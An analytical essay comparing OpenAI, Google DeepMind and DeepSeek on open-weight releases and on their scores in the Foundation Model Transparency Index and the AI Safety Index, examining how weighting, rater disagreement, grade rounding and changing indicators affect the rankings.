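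Supporters reply that a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one, which is the reasoning behind DeepSeek's release tiers. Keeping the model closed would then deprive defenders and researchers of it for no benefit. OpenAI's conduct with gpt-oss supports this. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below its High threshold. This tests an open model much better than counting refusals does, because it assumes that somebody will remove the safeguards.

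The same test would probably rule out releasing Astra's weights, since Astra crossed the threshold before anyone tried to make it more dangerous. The case for openness is very good for gpt-oss, Gemma and other models that add little to what attackers already have, but weak for a model that can attack well-protected systems by itself. V4.1 Flash is harder to judge because DeepSeek has published no risk results for it. Developers can't recall a model once they release its weights, so they have more reason than their closed competitors to publish such results before release.

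### Answers to the openness questions

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people download the weights, and on what licence? | **Specific.** Not for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two gpt-oss models are available under Apache 2.0. | **Specific.** Not for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemma 4 is available under Apache 2.0. | **Specific.** Yes for V4.1 Flash, under the MIT licence. |
| Who can use the model, where and at what price? | **Partial.** Prices for GPT-6 Astra are public. A price for GPT-6.2 Astra is missing. | **Partial.** Carbon in Search needs a subscription, a personal account, a supported country and a minimum age of 18. A price per token is missing. | **Partial.** Token prices and peak hours are public. The current age and country rules still need checking. |
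| Can disabled people use the product? | **Not assessed.** | **Not assessed.** | **Not assessed.** |

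## Combining scores into an overall comparison

DeepSeek lets anyone download its flagship model but publishes little about how it protects users, while OpenAI does nearly the opposite. In an overall score, the weight of each part, meaning its share of the total, determines how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in the other. Different reasonable weights can put any of the three companies first.

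### Three groups of questions with three different leaders

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a percentage in 15 dimensions, such as compute and risks. If all 15 count equally, Google averages 39.6%, OpenAI 38.4% and DeepSeek 32.9%.

A reader who only wants to know how companies build their models and who gets access to them can average the scores on the five relevant dimensions: data acquisition, data properties, compute, model information and model access. DeepSeek scored 17, 20, 44, 75 and 50 on these, for an average of 41.2. Google scored 33, 0, 11, 0 and 50, for an average of 18.8. OpenAI scored 8 on data acquisition and zero on the other four, for an average of 1.6.

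Another reader might care about risk and misuse, and average only the scores for risks, model mitigations, post-deployment monitoring, acceptable use policy and downstream mitigations. OpenAI then averages 74.2 (60, 80, 71, 60 and 100, in that order), Google 56.6 (20, 40, 43, 80 and 100) and DeepSeek 20 (20, 20, 0, 60 and 0).

| Dimensions counted | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 38.4 | **39.6** | 32.9 |
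| Building and access | 1.6 | 18.8 | **41.2** |
| Risk and misuse | **74.2** | 56.6 | 20.0 |
| The other five | 39.4 | **43.4** | 37.6 |

A researcher who wants to repeat a training run would choose the building and access group, and so would a newspaper checking whether a company trained on its articles. A bank that plans to offer its customers a chatbot would care more about risk and misuse. OpenAI's score of 74.2 measures how much the company discloses about its safety measures, not how well they work.

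Most readers would give both groups some weight, and the ranking depends on how much each gets. If building and access gets a share *w* of the weight and risk and misuse gets the rest, OpenAI scores 74.2 − 72.6*w*, Google scores 56.6 − 37.8*w*, and DeepSeek scores 20 + 21.2*w*. OpenAI leads until *w* reaches about 51 percent, Google leads from there to 62 percent, and DeepSeek leads above that. Google can lead overall without leading either group because it comes second in both.

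If someone picked weights for the three groups at random, with every combination equally likely, OpenAI would come first about 41 percent of the time, DeepSeek 30 percent and Google 29 percent, even though Google has the best equal-weighted average.

Even with equal weighting, the result depends on whether the weights apply to indicators or dimensions. The index's official totals (41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI and 32 for DeepSeek) count every indicator equally. Counting every dimension equally cuts Google's lead over OpenAI from 6 points to 1.2. One more point for OpenAI on model access would then add 1.7 points to its average and put it ahead. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI was not among the five companies that disclosed how they give outside researchers free credits, although it has run a programme that provides them. A clearer answer to that question might have put OpenAI ahead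 of Google when dimensions are weighted equally.

### The AI Safety Index's overall grades

In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and DeepSeek 0.47, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The Future of Life Institute gets each score by averaging a company's grades in six domains. The table compares these grades with those in the institute's Winter 2025 edition.

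| Domain | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → F |
| Current harms | C- → C | C → C | D+ → D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | F → F |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | C+ → C | C- → C- | D → F |
| Information sharing | B → B- | C → B- | C- → D- |
| Overall score | 2.31 → 2.28 | 2.08 → 2.01 | 1.02 → 0.47 |

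Domain weights matter much less here. DeepSeek has the lowest 2026 grade of the three in every domain, so no weighting could rank it above the others. OpenAI's grades equal or exceed Google DeepMind's in every domain, and their order might reverse only if nearly all the weight went to the three domains where they tie.

However, the choice of indicators already builds some weighting into the scores. One indicator in the safety index rewards companies for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do once it has released the weights. The index's Winter 2025 edition also advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". The transparency index gives a point for releasing them. Releasing weights, DeepSeek's most distinctive decision, therefore counts in its favour in the transparency index and probably against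 it in the safety index.

### From C+ to C on three hundredths of a point

OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03, but the summer report's table shows its grade dropping from C+ to C, while the text still gives it a C+. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, and the institute seems to round down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+.

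A change of 0.03 is too small to interpret. If one of five reviewers lowered OpenAI's grade in a domain by a full letter, the domain score would fall by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.033. Two of the panel's eight members also left between editions, and one person joined. Although the overall score barely changed, five of OpenAI's six domain grades did, of which two rose and three fell.

DeepSeek's fall from 1.02 to 0.47 is harder to dismiss, but some of it probably came from reviewers judging missing evidence more strictly. Its governance grade went from D to F even though the published facts about its structure and whistleblowing hardly changed.

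Averaging letter grades has its own problems. Moving from F to D- adds 0.7 points, while moving from D- to D adds only 0.3, so a failing company's first improvement raises its average more than twice as much as its next. Averages also let a strong domain make up for a weak one. A company with five As and an F would average 3.33, a B+, even if the F were for testing whether its models are dangerous.

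Someone mainly worried about catastrophes might prefer to judge each company by its worst domain. That would give OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and DeepSeek an F. The order is the same, but even the highest grade is poor.

The report also prints only letter grades for the domains, which makes it hard for readers to apply their own weights. Converting OpenAI's six grades back into numbers gives an average of 2.10, compared with its actual score of 2.28. For DeepSeek the result is 0.23, about half its actual score, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

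### How far off the scores could be

The transparency index publishes enough detail to estimate its errors. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 answers, compared with about 85 percent in the two earlier editions. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The companies' draft scores averaged about 31, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on 57 percent of the answers. The scorers' actual agreement was about three quarters of the way from 57 percent to 100 percent, which is good for judgements of this kind.

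They still disagreed 138 times, or about 11 times per company. If the discussions that settled these cases were no more accurate than coin tosses, a company's total could easily be three points too high or too low. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but three points is the whole gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

The companies' replies made a bigger difference. Companies gained 9.71 points on average by replying, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average gain is larger than the 9-point gap between Google and DeepSeek, the first and last of the three. A lead of this size could come from better disclosure or from a team that argued its case more persistently, though the order still has some meaning because each company had the same chance to reply.

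Simple errors can matter too. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta's as both 31 and 28, presumably because they left in figures from an earlier draft. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but reviewers check the method and can't be expected to recheck 1,300 scores.

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades for the AI Safety Index confidential, so nobody outside the institute can make a similar estimate for it. The institute could help readers by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers, which would still protect them.

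### Why last year's total is a poor baseline

OpenAI's transparency score fell from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, and Google's fell from 47 to 41. The scores for the two years are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Those nine can account for at most 9 of the 14 points OpenAI lost, so at least 5 must come from new or altered indicators.

Stanford University (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 and notes in the same sentence that the criteria changed. Anyone who repeats those figures should mention the change too. The companies, their models and the way the team collected information also changed.

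When the index changes its questions, ranks stay slightly more comparable across years than total scores, because every company faces the same new questions. Stanford CRFM reports that OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025 among the six companies scored every year. That is moderate evidence of a relative decline, although the new topics may have suited other companies better. The most reliable method is to compare a company's answers to the same question over time. For example, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which is a loss of transparency regardless of how the index is designed.

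The AI Safety Index's indicators have changed much less, but the change of panel still makes small movements in its totals unreliable.

### The raters' interests

The transparency team declares more ties than most raters do. Stanford has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which came first in the index. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, spent a year at Google as a postdoc and co-founded Together AI, a company that hosts open models. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, co-wrote the EU's code of practice, and the team aligned its data questions with the EU's form for training summaries. None of this shows bias towards any of the three companies, and readers can check Google's points one by one.

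The Future of Life Institute is motivated more by a cause than by commercial interest. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a call to take action. Several of its reviewers hold strong views about AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wants proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, a standard by which every company would fail on existential safety.

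Strict standards like Russell's lower every company's grade but don't necessarily change the ranking. Indicators that reward companies for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its campaigns are a bigger risk to the ranking. For example, the winter edition of the index lists completing the institute's survey as progress on transparency by Google DeepMind. The survey contains useful information, but a company could be just as open with the public without answering it.

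### Writing for the index

Companies respond to being scored, and this can be good. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) concludes that the index probably contributed to the improvement in transparency that year. If OpenAI published the size of its training data only to gain a point, the public would still learn it.

A score is less useful when a company learns only how to phrase its answers. Companies received example answers for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's disclosures copied their format. IBM also disclosed things no other company did, so its score didn't come only from following the format. But a company that studies the examples will probably score higher than an equally open one that doesn't, and DeepSeek didn't write a report.

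The AI Safety Index is open to the same problem. The winter edition listed ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". DeepSeek's list included answering the survey, signing the EU code and publishing a whistleblower policy. It also included making its models much safer on benchmarks, which would take more than modest effort. A company that wanted a quick gain would start with the signatures and policies. Raters can make this less attractive by also asking for evidence that policies are used, such as how many reports a whistleblowing channel received.

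### A profile with ranges and dates

A single rank loses most of this information, and the scores can change meaning as people repeat them. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called the summer results a "safety ranking", although the reviewers grade companies against a fixed standard, not one another. Krishan (2026) began *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. He meant to point out a contradiction, but those experts had given Anthropic a C+.

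A profile shows the parts of the comparison separately. In the profile below, each percentage range runs from a company's lowest-scoring dimension in a group to its highest. The ranges show how uneven the company's disclosure is and are not margins of error.

| | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on building and access | 0–8% | 0–50% | 17–75% | May to September 2025 |
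| Disclosure on risk and misuse | 60–100% | 20–100% | 0–60% | May to September 2025 |
| Other disclosure | 14–75% | 0–88% | 0–75% | May to September 2025 |
| AI Safety Index domain grades | D+ to B- | D to B- | F to D- | Up to 3 June 2026 |
| Important changes since | GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical for cybersecurity | Gemini 4 and a new head of the laboratory | First safety framework | Up to 5 December 2026 |

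The dates matter most for DeepSeek. Its F for safety frameworks was fair in June but predates its first framework. If reviewers gave the new framework a C, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by up to 0.33, to about 0.8, which is a D-. The institute released its last winter edition in December 2025, so new grades may come soon.

Replacing the profile with an average of the two indexes would be a mistake. Both indexes include system prompts, whistleblower policies and outside testing, so a combined score would count those subjects twice. It would also mix evidence about o3, Gemini 2.5 and R1 with evidence about models released a year later.

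### When a single score makes sense

A good argument for single scores is that people read them. A newspaper will print that OpenAI got a C, and a board member will ask why. Hardly anyone will ask about a 43 percent for post-deployment monitoring. A profile of separate scores also lets each company advertise its best one. DeepSeek could truthfully cite its openness about architecture, OpenAI its risk disclosure and Google its release policies. The companies would at least have to answer for their weak areas if each received a total score.

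Some decisions also need a single answer. A public agency that can buy only one service has to weigh a low price against missing safety results, and a written formula for doing so is easier to challenge than an official's general impression.

Anyone who publishes a single score should also publish the weights and state how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. A gap smaller than the likely scoring error should count as a tie, which would probably put OpenAI and DeepSeek level on the official transparency total. Buyers should set their weights before they see the scores, because afterwards they can easily choose weights that favour the product they already wanted.
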